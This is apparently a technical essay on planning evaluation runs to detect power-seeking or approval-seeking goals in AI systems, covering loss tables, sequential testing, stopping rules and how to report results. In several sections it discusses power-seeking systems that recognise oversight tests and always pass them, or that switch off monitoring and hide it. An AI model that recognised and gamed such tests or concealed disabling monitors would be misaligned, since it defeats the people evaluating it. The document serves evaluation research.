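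A developer can therefore set a tolerance and count any decision with a loss below it as good enough. With a tolerance of 5 in the running example, retraining is good enough for a system with the intended goal, at a loss of 2, as well as for an approval-seeking one. The algorithm then doesn't need to separate those two goals, only to distinguish power-seeking from the rest. This handles small losses well, but above the tolerance, a loss of 10 counts the same as a loss of 1,000. Javdani and colleagues also assume tests without noise, so the developer would have to handle noise separately.

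### Which shortcut to use

A developer who can fill in the loss table and has only a few hypotheses and tests doesn't need a shortcut. Otherwise, the choice of shortcut depends mainly on how many confusions between hypotheses would cause large losses and whether the developer can choose tests one at a time.

1. Begin by merging hypotheses that call for the same decision, or for decisions whose difference in loss is small enough to ignore. In the running example, this did more to correct the ranking than any weight.
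2. If one dangerous hypothesis remains against everything else, score the tests by their information about that single question. Reserve some runs for the other questions, since this score ignores them. A weight on the hypothesis is useful only for comparing it with other questions in the same score.
3. If there are several costly pairs and the developer has to fix the plan in advance, use the max-min rule and divide each separation by the separation required.
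4. If there are several costly pairs and the developer can choose each test after seeing the last result, use the Box-Hill sum with pair costs and recalculate it every time. Before stopping, check that no costly pair has been left unseparated.
5. If there are many hypotheses, few decisions and nearly noise-free tests, use EC², or Hyperedge Cutting when several decisions would be acceptable. Leave the edge weights as products of priors if the guarantee matters.

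## Limiting what the protection costs in overall efficiency

Runs used to test a dangerous hypothesis can't be used to test the probable goals. In the running example, this loses almost no information overall. The plan with 15 grading runs and 5 oversight runs gives better protection and also yields more information about the system's goal, about 1.02 bits out of a possible 1.04, compared with about 0.98 for the plan with 19 and 1. The loss becomes large when the budget is tight or the list of goals is long.

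### Sixteen hypotheses

Suppose there are 16 goal hypotheses, with priors of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The last two both have a prior of 1/32,768, so that the priors sum to 1. The developer can test whether any chosen group of hypotheses contains the true one, and the test results are always correct. The developer keeps testing until only one hypothesis is left.

The plan with the lowest average number of tests checks the hypotheses one at a time, starting with the most probable. Half the time it finishes after one test, and on average it needs just under 2. But if either of the two least probable hypotheses is true, it needs 15. A balanced plan, which halves the list with each test, always needs 4.

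Suppose only one of the two rarest hypotheses is dangerous. The developer can ask about it first, or at some later point, and otherwise follow the plan that does best on average.

| Plan | Average tests | Tests if the dangerous hypothesis is true | Most tests for any hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best average | 2.0 | 15 | 15 |
| Balanced | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Dangerous hypothesis first | 3.0 | 1 | 15 |
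| Dangerous hypothesis second | 2.5 | 2 | 15 |
| Dangerous hypothesis fourth | 2.125 | 4 | 15 |

The balanced plan and the plan in the last row both find the dangerous hypothesis in 4 tests, but the balanced plan adds two tests to the average, while the other adds an eighth of a test. Protecting one named hypothesis can therefore require far fewer extra tests on average than protecting all of them equally.

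These delays matter most when testing might stop early. With a budget of four tests, the plan with the best average identifies the true hypothesis 15 times out of 16, but it never identifies the dangerous one.

Bellala, Bhavnani and Scott (2010), in *Query Learning with Exponential Query Costs*, prove a formula that explains the prices in the table:

average number of tests = H(prior) + Σ πₐ [1 − H(ρₐ)], summed over every point a at which the plan runs a test

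Here πₐ is the probability that testing reaches point a, and ρₐ is the probability of the more likely answer there. H(ρₐ) is the entropy of the answer at that point, which is 1 bit for an even split. Every test in the best-average plan splits the remaining probability evenly, so the sum is zero and the average equals the entropy of the prior. A question about the dangerous hypothesis almost always gets a "no", so it wastes nearly a whole test. Asking it fourth instead of first reduces the average waste, because the developer then runs it only one time in eight instead of every time.

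### When protecting one hypothesis is not cheap

The protection adds few tests on average only when there are few dangerous hypotheses. If the developer tests for two of them separately at the start, the average rises to 4.0 tests, the same as for the balanced plan, and testing for a third raises it to 5.0. The developer can avoid this increase by using a single test that covers the whole group. If the eight rarest hypotheses were all dangerous, for example, the developer could first test whether the true one is among them. That plan needs about 3 tests on average and finds any of the eight in 4.

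The loss of efficiency also depends on how reliable the test is and how many resources it uses. The oversight test in the running example misses a power-seeking system in 40% of runs, so it takes five runs to bring the chance of a miss down to 1%. Doing all five at the start would raise the average number of runs in the 16-hypothesis example from 2 to about 7. A test that uses ten times the resources of the others adds the equivalent of 10 ordinary runs to the average if it comes first, and 1.25 if it comes fourth.

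Some errors don't go away with repetition. In *Group-based query learning for rapid diagnosis in time-critical situations*, Bellala, Bhavnani and Scott (2009) give the example of someone exposed to a toxic chemical who doesn't report a symptom because it hasn't developed yet. Asking again produces the same wrong answer. In *Optimal Decision Tree with Noisy Outcomes*, Jia, Navidi and colleagues study test plans for errors of this kind. A power-seeking system that recognises the oversight test poses the same problem, so the developer needs a different test rather than more runs.

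Testing for the dangerous hypothesis fourth is safe only if the earlier tests can't make it look like a common one. This condition holds in the 16-hypothesis example because the answers are always right. In the running example, the grading test can give a misleading result, so a developer might stop before running the oversight test.

Finally, the developer has to name the right hypothesis. If the dangerous one is the other of the two rarest hypotheses, all three plans that single out one hypothesis still take 15 tests to find it.

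### Plans that bound both costs

A developer who doesn't know which rare hypothesis to protect can limit the worst case for all of them without giving up much of the average. Saettler, Laber and Cicalese (2014), in *Trading off Worst and Expected Cost in Decision Tree Problems*, show how to combine two plans for this purpose. One has an expected cost of E and the other has a worst cost of W. The developer chooses a positive number r, and then:

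1. Follow the plan with the low expected cost, as long as the total spent stays below rW.
2. If the next test would bring the total to rW or more, skip it and switch to the plan with the low worst cost, applied only to the hypotheses that remain.

The combined plan costs at most (1 + r)W in the worst case and at most (1 + 1/r)E on average. The worst-case bound holds because the developer spends at most rW before the switch and at most W after it. The average bound follows from comparing the two plans on each hypothesis. If the developer finds the hypothesis before the switch, its cost is the same under both plans. If not, the original plan would have cost at least rW, and the combined plan costs at most rW + W, which is at most 1 + 1/r times as much. Since no hypothesis's cost grows by more than this factor, neither does the average, whatever the priors are.

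In the 16-hypothesis example, W is 4 and E is about 2. With r = 1, the developer asks about the three most probable hypotheses and then switches to the balanced plan. This takes at most 7 tests and averages about 2.25, within the guaranteed limits of 8 and 4. The combined plan cuts the worst case from 15 tests to 7 and raises the average by about a quarter of a test.

When all tests cost the same, Saettler and colleagues prove a better bound on the average cost. A single switching point might fall just before the original plan would have finished for many hypotheses, so they try a range of switching points and keep the best, which can't be worse than the average over that range.

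| r | Worst cost, at most | Expected cost, at most | Expected cost if all tests cost the same, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 W | 3 E | 2.6 E |
| 1 | 2 W | 2 E | 1.67 E |
| 2 | 3 W | 1.5 E | 1.25 E |
| 4 | 5 W | 1.25 E | 1.08 E |

Saettler and colleagues also cite a result by Milidiú and Laber for the case where the developer can test any group of hypotheses, as in the example. If the developer allows c tests more than the smallest possible worst case, some plan has an average number of tests at most 1/φ^(c−1) above the lowest possible average, where φ is the golden ratio, about 1.62. In the example, the smallest possible worst case is 4 tests, so a limit of 7 adds at most 0.38 of a test to the average, and a limit of 9 adds at most 0.15.

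A developer can add protection for a named hypothesis to the combined plan by asking about the three most probable hypotheses, then the dangerous one, and then switching to the balanced plan. This takes 4 tests for the dangerous hypothesis, at most 8 for any other, and about 2.4 on average. It is sensible for a developer who has one specific worry but doesn't fully trust the list.

### Building a plan from scratch

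Saettler and colleagues' method starts from two good plans, which may be hard to find when the list of hypotheses is long and only certain tests are available. Cicalese, Laber and Saettler (2018), in *Decision Trees for Function Evaluation Simultaneous Optimization of Worst and Expected Cost*, give an algorithm that builds a single plan directly. The plan's expected cost and worst cost are each at most the lowest possible multiplied by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of hypotheses. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a slower-growing factor unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Cicalese and colleagues consider both costs because the probabilities may be rough estimates and because a slow diagnosis can be fatal in some medical emergencies.

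Lowering the worst cost doesn't always raise the expected cost. A small example in the paper has five possibilities, three possible conclusions, and tests that cost 2, 1 and 3. The paper's illustrative plan starts with the test that costs 1, and has an expected cost of 4.9 and a worst cost of 6. Starting with the test that costs 3 reduces the expected cost to 4.6 and the worst cost to 5, because that test splits the possibilities more usefully. A developer should look for improvements like this before accepting a trade-off.

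The bound for EC², the edge-cutting algorithm, depends on the smallest prior, so adding one very improbable hypothesis weakens it. Zhuo and Nagarajan (2025), in *A Simple Approximation Algorithm for Optimal Decision Tree*, analyse a rule whose bound depends only on the number of hypotheses, m. The rule picks the test expected to eliminate the most hypotheses per unit of cost, and its expected cost is at most 8(1 + ln m) times the lowest possible. For 16 hypotheses that factor is about 30, which is lower than the EC² bound only if the smallest prior is below about one in two million.

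The guarantee covers only the average number of tests, but the rule also helps with the worst case because it counts eliminated hypotheses instead of adding up their probabilities. In the 16-hypothesis example, the first test checks whether the true hypothesis is among the three most probable. A "yes" would eliminate 13 hypotheses and a "no" would eliminate 3, so the expected number eliminated is 11.75. Repeating the rule takes about 2.6 tests on average and 7 or 8 in the worst case, depending on how the developer breaks ties.

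### Making each extra test cost more

The switch from one plan to another is abrupt. Bellala and colleagues' 2010 paper offers a gradual alternative, in which each additional test costs more than the one before. They give a hypothesis that takes d tests to identify a cost of λ^d, average these costs over the prior, and convert the result back into a number of tests:

exponential cost = log_λ (Σᵢ pᵢ λ^(dᵢ))

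The parameter λ is above 1. The exponential cost approaches the average number of tests as λ approaches 1, and the worst-case number as λ grows without limit.

With λ = 2, one more test doubles a hypothesis's contribution to the sum. In the example's best-average plan, a hypothesis with half the prior of another takes one more test, so each hypothesis contributes 1. The sum is 16 and the exponential cost is 4, the same as for the balanced plan. When a developer can test any group, a modified form of Huffman's algorithm, best known from data compression, finds the plan with the lowest exponential cost.

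| Plan | Average tests | Most tests | Exponential cost with λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best average | 2.0 | 15 | 4.0 |
| Balanced | 4 | 4 | 4.0 |
| Best exponential cost | 2.3 | 8 | 2.6 |

The last plan has a slightly higher average and worst case than the combined plan with r = 1. But it takes only 3 tests to find the fourth hypothesis, which has a prior of 1/16, while the combined plan can take 7.

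When only some groups can be tested, Bellala and colleagues choose one test at a time with a rule they call λ-GBS, an extension of generalized binary search. For each set of hypotheses S that an answer could leave, with total prior p(S), the rule calculates

D(S) = [Σ (pᵢ / p(S))^α]^(1/α), summed over the hypotheses in S, where α = 1 / (1 + log₂ λ)

The rule then averages D over the possible answers, weighted by their probabilities, and picks the test with the lowest average. With λ = 2, D is a kind of effective number of hypotheses. It equals n for n equally probable hypotheses and about 5.8 for the 16 in the example, because most of those are very improbable. As λ approaches 1, the rule becomes ordinary generalized binary search. For very large λ, it becomes binary search with equal priors and ignores the developer's probabilities. A higher λ therefore also makes the plan less sensitive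 to a wrong prior.

In *Extensions of Generalized Binary Search to Group Identification and Exponential Costs*, Bellala, Bhavnani and Scott are motivated by the problem of identifying a toxic chemical by asking victims about their symptoms. An ordinary plan may take too long to identify a rare chemical, and each further question delays treatment. They tested λ-GBS on a database for US emergency workers that links 298 chemicals to 79 symptoms. In each of 100 repetitions, they randomly assigned unequal priors to the chemicals. Over a range of values of λ, λ-GBS had a lower exponential cost than ordinary binary search or binary search with equal priors. The ranking was the same on artificial data with 400 objects and 200 questions, where λ-GBS also came close to the theoretical minimum. But these comparisons use the cost that λ-GBS was designed to reduce, and don't show how many questions it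 would save for a particular rare chemical.

In earlier work on the same database, Bellala and colleagues found that ordinary binary search needed an average of 8.3 questions to identify a chemical, compared with 20.3 for questions in random order. No plan could average fewer than 8.2 if all the chemicals were equally probable. They also tried to identify only the chemical's group, such as pesticides or corrosive acids, since that may be enough to choose a treatment. The best method needed 7.8 questions on average, and ordinary binary search needed 7.9. Reducing 298 chemicals to 16 groups saved little because chemicals in the same group often cause different symptoms, and chemicals in different groups often cause the same ones. Merging goal hypotheses that call for the same decision will also save little if the available tests don't separate the merged groups well.

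Exponential cost protects hypotheses because they are rare, so it treats a harmless hypothesis and a dangerous one the same if they have the same prior. A developer worried about one particular goal should still move the test for it earlier by hand.

### When the priors are wrong

A limit on the worst case partly protects against bad priors. In the 16-hypothesis example, suppose the dangerous hypothesis has a true probability of 1% instead of 0.003%. The average number of tests for the supposedly best plan rises only from 2.0 to about 2.1, which hardly reveals the mistake. But the chance of needing 15 tests rises more than 160-fold, from about 0.006% to about 1%.

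Dinitz, Lavastida and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Search with Distributional Predictions*, study what a wrong prior has to cost when someone searches a sorted list. Their algorithm uses a number of questions that grows in proportion to

H(p) + log η

where p is the true distribution and η measures the error in the predicted one, as the amount of probability in the wrong place multiplied by how far along the list it has to move. They prove that no algorithm can do better by more than a constant factor. *Tree Search With Distributional Predictions* (2026) extends the result from lists to trees, and shows that neither term can be avoided there.

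Because of the logarithm, a well-hedged plan can still perform well when the prior is very bad. If one of the two rarest hypotheses is certainly true, the entropy is zero, but the best-average plan still takes 15 tests, while the balanced plan takes 4 in this case too. Goal hypotheses have no natural order, so the size of η would depend on how the developer happened to list them, but hedging is still worthwhile.

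### Shares, limits and compound criteria

A developer usually has a fixed budget and must decide how much of it to spend on protection. Suppose the developer in the running example has the budget for only 5 runs instead of 20. After the grading runs, they name the more probable goal, either the intended one or approval-seeking, and investigate after any oversight flag.

| Grading runs | Oversight runs | Chance that the developer confuses the intended goal with approval-seeking | Chance of missing a power-seeking system |
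|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0.8% | 100% |
| 4 | 1 | 2.3% | 40% |
| 3 | 2 | 2.8% | 16% |
| 2 | 3 | 8.0% | 6.4% |
| 1 | 4 | 9.9% | 2.6% |
| 0 | 5 | 39% | 1.0% |

With a **reserved share**, the developer sets aside a fixed part of the budget for the dangerous hypothesis, such as 40%, or 2 of the 5 runs. If the share is s, everything else takes at most 1/(1 − s) times as long, which is 1.67 times for a share of 40%. The developer doesn't need a prior or a loss for the dangerous hypothesis, so people who disagree about both can still agree on a share. But a share doesn't guarantee any particular level of protection. If power-seeking systems raise a flag in only 20% of runs, two oversight runs miss 64% of these systems.

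With a **limit on the probability of a miss**, the developer decides how much risk is acceptable and then uses the remaining runs as efficiently as possible. If a dangerous system raises a flag with probability f in each independent run, keeping the probability of a miss at or below m takes

n ≥ ln m / ln(1 − f)

runs. With an f of 60% and a limit of 10%, that is 3 runs. With an f of 20% it is 11, more than the whole budget. The limit therefore shows when a test is too weak or a budget too small, which a share would conceal. Its weakness is that it ignores the price. Going from 2 oversight runs to 3 lowers the chance of a miss from 16% to 6.4%, but nearly triples the chance of confusing the two common goals. The developer should draw up a table like the one above before fixing the limit.

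A **compound criterion** combines two scores into one. Each score becomes an *efficiency*, which is the plan's score divided by the highest score that any plan with the same budget could achieve. The developer then chooses a weight w between 0 and 1 and maximises

(overall efficiency)^(1−w) × (efficiency for the dangerous hypothesis)^w

Because the formula multiplies the efficiencies, a plan that gives no information about one of the questions scores zero. This provides some of the protection of a max-min criterion without basing the whole plan on the worst-separated pair.

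In the running example, separation adds up over runs. If the overall score is the separation between the two common goals, a plan's efficiency on that score is its share of grading runs. Its efficiency for the dangerous hypothesis, measured by that hypothesis's separation from the intended goal, is its share of oversight runs. The compound criterion is then highest when the share of oversight runs is exactly w, so it gives the same plan as a reserved share. The two methods differ when one test separates several pairs. A compound criterion counts such a test toward all of them, while a reserved share requires the developer to decide which part of the budget the test belongs to.

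Whichever method they use, developers should report both efficiencies, so that readers who would have chosen a different w can see how much of each the plan gives up. They should report the probabilities of error alongside them, because those also depend on the number of runs. With an efficiency of 40% for the dangerous hypothesis, the chance of a miss is 16% after 5 runs and 0.07% after 20.

The devices can also be combined. A developer could require a chance of a miss below 10% but refuse to spend more than half the budget on meeting that requirement. If both conditions can't be met, the developer should find a better test or increase the budget. A developer who trusts the loss table can skip these devices and choose the plan with the highest value.

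### The case against heavy weighting

In the 16-hypothesis example, asking about the dangerous hypothesis first adds a test in nearly every case and saves 14 tests in one case out of 32,768. That is worthwhile only if a one-test delay in finding the dangerous hypothesis is at least 2,340 times as bad as a one-test delay in finding a common one. Asking about it fourth is worthwhile once that ratio reaches about 370. Moving it from fourth to first saves only three more tests and requires a ratio of about 9,600, because these last steps add far more tests to the common cases for each test they save.

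Common faults also do damage before they are found. Approval-seeking has a prior of 39% in the running example, and its loss of 10 is too low for a system that does long tasks with little supervision. For such a system, weighting power-seeking heavily would take testing effort away from another serious danger that is far more probable.

The loss table shows when it is worth replacing grading runs with oversight runs. Over 1,000 systems with the example's priors, 10 are power-seeking. A plan with 3 grading runs and 2 oversight runs catches about 8 of them, which reduces the loss by about 8,400 units compared with a plan of 5 grading runs. It also leads to about 19 more confusions between the common goals, which add about 100 units of loss. Leaving aside false alarms, the protection is therefore well worth having at a prior of 1%.

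If the prior were 0.01%, an average of one system in 10,000 would be power-seeking. Catching it 84% of the time would prevent an average loss of 840 units, but the extra confusions would lose about 990. The developer would use 20,000 oversight runs on a hypothesis that was false for all but one of the systems, and would do slightly worse overall.

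## Ordering the tests, stopping, and reading flags and clean results

Most of the plans so far fixed the number of runs in advance. In *sequential testing*, the developer looks at each result before deciding whether to stop or run another test. Abraham Wald first studied sequential testing for two hypotheses and a single, repeated test. In 1959 Herman Chernoff extended it to cases where the experimenter also chooses which test to run next.

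### How many clean results are enough

Suppose that leaving a power-seeking system in use has a loss of L = 10,000, so the developer would withhold an untested system. Each clean oversight result multiplies the odds of power-seeking by 0.40/0.95 = 0.42. After n clean results in a row, retraining has a lower expected loss than withholding once

0.01 × L × 0.42ⁿ < 18.6

The 18.6 is the expected loss from withholding harmless systems (19.8) minus the expected loss from retraining systems that didn't need it (1.2). The table gives the smallest n for three values of L and three flag rates under power-seeking.

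| L | Flag rate 60% | Flag rate 20% | Flag rate 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2 | 10 | 32 |
| 100,000 | 5 | 24 | 74 |
| 1,000,000 | 8 | 37 | 117 |

At a flag rate of 60%, a tenfold rise in the loss adds three clean results. A fall in the flag rate from 60% to 10% multiplies the number by about 15. Taking logarithms shows why:

n > ln(0.01 × L / 18.6) / ln(0.95 / 0.40)

The number of runs needed depends logarithmically on the prior and the loss, but is inversely proportional to the separation between the two hypotheses. A developer who misjudges the loss by a factor of ten will therefore be off by about three runs, while one who misjudges the flag rate by a factor of six may be off by thirty.

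The table also understates the effect of a low flag rate, because it assumes that every result is clean. A harmless system raises a flag in 5% of runs, so it has only a 19% chance of completing 32 runs without one. Offsetting the evidence from one flag takes three further clean results if power-seeking systems raise a flag in 60% of runs, and 13 if they do so in 10%. With false alarms included, a harmless system needs on average about 2.5 runs to reach the threshold for L = 10,000 at the 60% rate, and about 100 at the 10% rate.

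Naghshvar and Javidi prove a general version. Let K be the loss from a wrong answer, measured in test runs, and suppose that i is the true hypothesis. Apart from a constant, the number of runs needed to rule out j is at least about

[log K − log(pᵢ/pⱼ)] / D(Pᵢ‖Pⱼ)

where D is the divergence for the test that best separates the two. If the intended goal is the true one, an oversight run yields 1.01 bits against power-seeking at the 60% flag rate and 0.024 bits at the 10% rate.

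Formulas like this are most accurate when the tolerated error is very small. *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (Balsubramani, 2026) compared such limits with the number of observations that testing procedures used on published data, including items from a national science assessment. A bound based on the procedures' actual error rates came much closer to the measured number than the classical limit did. With only a few hypotheses, the developer should count the runs exactly, as in the table.

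### When to stop

When the number of clean results first reaches the number in the table, retraining is barely better than withholding. This is why the third oversight run was worth so much at L = 10,000.

Naghshvar and Javidi's policies stop when the expected loss from a wrong answer is no more than the cost of one further run. No test is worth running after that, because it could save at most the remaining expected loss. If an oversight run costs 1 unit on the scale of the loss table, the developer reaches this point after 6 clean results at L = 10,000, 8 at 100,000 and 11 at 1,000,000. The best stopping point may be earlier.

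A developer who checks after every run can stop as soon as the results look good, but Balsubramani restates a theorem that limits how often this can mislead them. If a hypothesis is true, the probability that the likelihood ratio against it *ever* reaches 1/α is at most α, however long testing goes on and however the experimenter chooses the tests. At L = 10,000, the developer needs a likelihood ratio of 5.4 against power-seeking before retraining, so at most 19% of power-seeking systems would ever reach it. At L = 1,000,000, the required ratio is 538 and the limit is 0.19%. Both limits assume that the flag rates are right.

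### When repeating the test stops helping

The counts so far rely on independent runs, but a system that recognises the oversight test once will probably recognise it again.

Suppose that a fifth of power-seeking systems always behave in this test as a system with the intended goal would. The condition for retraining becomes

0.01 × L × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.42ⁿ) < 18.6

The left side stays above 0.002 × L however large n is, and 0.002 × L is 20 when L is 10,000. No number of clean results is now enough, although two were enough before.

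For repetition to work at all, the share of power-seeking systems that always pass must be below 18.6% at L = 10,000, below 1.86% at 100,000, and below 0.19% at 1,000,000. This limit is inversely proportional to the loss itself, not to its logarithm. At the largest loss, eight clean results are easy to collect, but the developer must also show that fewer than about one in 540 power-seeking systems would always pass. It is hard to imagine evidence that could show this for a single test.

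A different test can solve the problem. Suppose a second test has the same flag rates of 60% and 5%, and systems that always pass the oversight test are no better than others at passing it. At L = 10,000, two clean results on the oversight test and one on the second test are then enough to justify retraining. But if half of the systems that always pass the oversight test also always pass the second test, the second test only halves the floor. The second test should therefore differ in whatever might let a system recognize the first as a test, such as the setting, the kind of temptation or the way the monitoring works.

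### Which test to run next

Chernoff's rule, as Naghshvar and Javidi describe it, starts from the hypothesis that is currently most probable. The experimenter picks the test that best separates it from every other hypothesis. If no single test does this, they pick at random from a mix of tests, in proportions set by the max-min criterion. The mixes for the running example are as follows.

| Most probable hypothesis | Grading runs | Oversight runs |
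|---|---|---|
| Intended | 28% | 72% |
| Approval-seeking | 100% | 0% |
| Power-seeking | 0% | 100% |

When the intended goal is the leading hypothesis, oversight runs get the larger share because each one yields less evidence, 1.01 bits compared with 2.54 for a grading run. Chernoff's rule therefore spends nearly three quarters of the runs on a hypothesis with a 1% prior, even though the rule doesn't weight hypotheses by their consequences. The prior only affects which hypothesis leads, and the loss only affects when testing stops.

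Chernoff proved that as the loss from an error grows, the total cost under this rule gets close, in relative terms, to the lowest possible. The proof is of little use when losses are small or budgets are short. Naghshvar and Javidi also object that Chernoff treats the number of hypotheses as fixed, and so doesn't account for how long it takes to search a long list. They show that if the list of equally probable hypotheses is long enough and the loss is low enough, the best policy is to guess without running any tests.

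The leading hypothesis may also be wrong early on. One of Naghshvar and Javidi's policies therefore starts with a mix of tests that separates every pair of hypotheses, and switches to Chernoff's rule when the probability of some hypothesis passes a threshold above 50%. In the running example, this mix is again 28% grading and 72% oversight.

A developer doesn't always need to choose each test based on earlier results. Nitinawarat, Atia and Veeravalli (2012), in *Controlled Sensing for Multihypothesis Testing*, prove that with two hypotheses and a fixed number of runs, repeating the single best test makes the probability of error fall as fast as any adaptive plan can. They also give an example with three hypotheses where adapting does strictly better. When the number of runs isn't fixed, they analyse the risk attached to each possible conclusion instead of one overall probability of error.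 This suits a developer for whom wrongly concluding "intended" is much worse than any other mistake.

### When some tests cost more than others

Suppose an oversight run costs ten times as much as a grading run because staff have to build a realistic setting for it. Dividing the evidence from each test by its cost before applying Chernoff's rule would then waste money. The oversight test would appear to yield only 0.10 bits, so the rule would increase its share to 96% of runs to make up for the weaker evidence. Grading runs would become so rare that ruling out approval-seeking would cost nearly ten times as much as ruling out both rivals with the 28-to-72 mix.

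Vershinin, Cohen and Gurewitz (2025), in *Active Sequential Hypothesis Testing with Non-Homogeneous Costs*, show that the experimenter should instead maximise

average evidence per run against the closest rival / average cost per run

In simulations with 32 hypotheses and 16 tests, this method reduced the average cost by up to 90% compared with the shortcut and by up to 50% compared with Chernoff's original rule, which does not include costs.

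In the running example, the corrected rule leaves the mix at 28 to 72, because each rival goal has only one test that separates it from the intended goal. Costs change the mix when several tests can separate the same rival. If a crude oversight test flagged 20% of power-seeking systems at a tenth of the price of the realistic one, it would yield 0.136 bits per unit of money instead of 0.101, so a developer following the rule would choose it. But a crude test is probably easier for the system to recognise, so the developer should first check whether repeated runs of it are close to independent.

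### When one wrong conclusion is much worse

Kartik, Nayyar and Mitra (2019), in *Fixed-horizon Active Hypothesis Testing*, study a problem with the same imbalance as the developer's. An experimenter has a fixed number of runs and wants to avoid declaring a system safe when it has a fault, but can tolerate a moderate number of false alarms. The experimenter may also declare the result inconclusive. The aim is to minimise

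probability of declaring "safe" when the system is unsafe

while keeping the probability of declaring a safe system safe at or above a chosen level.

Kartik and colleagues declare the system safe only if the odds of "safe" have risen by at least a factor e^θ since the start. An unsafe system then passes with probability at most e^(−θ), whatever tests the experimenter chose. Suppose our developer plans 10 oversight runs and wants no more than 1% of power-seeking systems to pass, so the odds against power-seeking must rise at least 100-fold. Ten clean results raise them about 5,700-fold, and nine clean results with one flag raise them 200-fold. Eight clean results with two flags raise them only 7-fold, which is too little to pass.

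| Flags allowed in 10 runs | Harmless systems declared safe | Power-seeking systems declared safe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 0.01% |
| 1 | 91% | 0.17% |

Allowing one flag is therefore much better for harmless systems and stays well within the limit. The remaining 9% of harmless systems get an inconclusive result, and the developer can examine them further.

Kartik and colleagues show that the probability of wrongly declaring the system safe falls exponentially with the number of runs. The best possible rate depends on the closest rival under the best mix of tests. For declaring that a system has the intended goal, the best mix is again 28 to 72.

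A random mix can still do badly over a realistic number of runs. In one simulation, a system is either safe or has a fault near one of two noisy sensors, and the experimenter reads one sensor at a time. After 500 readings, choosing the sensor near the currently more probable fault had reduced wrong "safe" declarations about 20-fold (13 decibels) compared with choosing at random, although the long-run rate was the same for both methods.

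Concentrating on the more probable fault can also be inefficient. In a second version, Kartik and colleagues added two sensors, each slightly worse at detecting one fault but able to give some evidence about the other. Chernoff's older rule never uses the new sensors because it picks the test that best separates "safe" from its most probable alternative. Yet alternating between the new sensors yields about 38% more evidence against each fault than alternating between the original two. A developer should likewise prefer a test that gives evidence about several dangerous goals, even if a narrower test is slightly better for the goal that currently seems most likely.

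### What a single flag or clean result means

Suppose the developer runs the oversight test once on each of 1,000 systems with the example's priors. The average numbers are as follows.

| | Power-seeking | Harmless | Share power-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | 6 | 49.5 | 10.8% |
| Clean result | 4 | 940.5 | 0.42% |

About eight in nine flags are false alarms. A flag still justifies withholding the system while somebody investigates, but it would probably be wrong to announce that the test had caught a power-seeking system. A clean result doesn't prove that a system is safe either, since 4 of the 10 power-seeking systems pass the test.

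Running the same test again is the simplest follow-up to a flag. If the runs are independent, a second flag raises the probability that the system is power-seeking from 10.8% to 59%, and a clean result lowers it to 4.9%. But false alarms may not be independent. Suppose they all come from the 5% of harmless systems that misunderstand the scenario and fail it every time. The test would always flag those systems again, but it would flag a power-seeking one again only 60% of the time, so a second flag would lower the probability from 10.8% to 6.8%. A version of the test that removes the likely misunderstanding would be more useful.

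Reading what the system did also helps, because "flag" covers both switching off the monitoring by accident and switching it off and then hiding the fact. Suppose that power-seeking systems switch off the monitoring and hide it in 30% of runs, and harmless ones do so in 0.1% (invented figures, like the others). A flag with concealment would raise the probability of power-seeking to 75%, and one without would raise it only to 5.8%. The developer should define these finer outcomes before testing, because it is easy to read a transcript as sinister or innocent after seeing it.

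The number of flags also matters. One flag in five independent runs puts the probability of power-seeking at 0.38%, below its starting value, because the four clean results outweigh the flag. Two flags in five put it at 9.8%. Investigating after any flag is still reasonable, since an investigation is a much smaller burden than a disaster, but the investigators should know that a single flag among several clean results is weak evidence.

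### Reporting the results

Consequence weights help the developer choose tests, but they must not affect the probability in the final report. Iqbal and Rainforth (2026), in *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers*, show why the choice of tests needs no correction. The probability of everything that happened, if hypothesis i is true, is a product over the runs t:

Π [probability of choosing test t, given the results so far] × [probability of its outcome, given i]

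The developer chooses tests without knowing the system's goal, so the first factor is the same for every hypothesis and cancels in Bayes' theorem. Kartik and colleagues make the same observation. Two developers with the same prior who ran the same tests and got the same results should report the same probability, even if one chose the tests with a weight of 100 on power-seeking and the other chose them by information gain.

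If the decision to stop depends only on the results, a developer can also stop after the second clean run or the tenth without adjusting the calculation.

Leaving out results is different, because the probability of the report then depends on how the developer chose which results to include. Suppose the developer gets one flag in five oversight runs, decides that the flagged run was faulty, and publishes the four clean results. A reader would calculate a 0.03% probability of power-seeking from those four. With all five runs, the probability is 0.38%, 12 times as high. The developer may have good reasons to discard a run, but the report should list it and give the reason.

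Readers need the prior and the assumed flag rates as well as the likelihood ratio. If the conclusion depends on the runs being independent, the report should give the share of dangerous systems that would have to pass every time to overturn it. The part of the report that explains the choice of tests should also include the losses and the weights.

### When somebody else makes the decision

The value of a test depends on the developer making the best decision after each outcome. But a company's board, a regulator or a customer may decide instead, using a rule the developer can't change. Iqbal and Rainforth call the experimenter's expected loss in this case the *usage risk*, and divide it into two parts:

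usage risk = lowest achievable expected loss + incompatibility cost

The *incompatibility cost* is the extra loss that results when the other party acts differently from how the experimenter would have acted on the same results. It depends on which tests are run, because some results are more likely than others to lead to a bad decision.

Suppose the loss is again 1,000, but a board withholds any system whose probability of power-seeking is above 1.2%. Below that, the developer can choose between releasing and retraining. Without a test, the probability is 1% and the developer retrains, with an expected loss of 11.2. If the developer runs the grading test, a clean result raises the probability to 1.5%, as before, and the board withholds the system. Running the test therefore raises the expected loss to 12.7, so its value is −1.5, down from 0.69 when the developer made the decision. The oversight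 test is still worth 5.07, because the board acts on its results exactly as the developer would.

A customer who rejects every system that any test flags would do more harm. The grading test flags 41% of cases, nearly all of them systems that need only retraining. If the customer rejects every flagged system and accepts the rest unchanged, the expected loss is 17.6.

Iqbal and Rainforth give the exact condition for this kind of harm when the decision depends only on the probabilities. More informative data can never raise the average loss if the expected loss under the other party's rule, plotted against those probabilities, is a concave curve, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points never rises above it. If the curve isn't concave, some more informative experiment does worse than a less informative one. Under the board's rule, the loss jumps from about 13 to nearly 20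 at a probability of 1.2%, so the curve isn't concave.

Their experiments show how much the other party's rule can change the best design. In one, a manufacturer inspects a batch of goods and a sceptical customer decides whether to accept it. The batch has 16 zones, and the manufacturer can make up to 30 inspections, each of which destroys some goods. The customer suspects four zones and accepts the batch only if at least 80% sure that it is good.

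| How the manufacturer inspects | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Takes account of the customer's rule | 0.265 |
| Aims at its own best decision, uses all 30 inspections | 0.414 |
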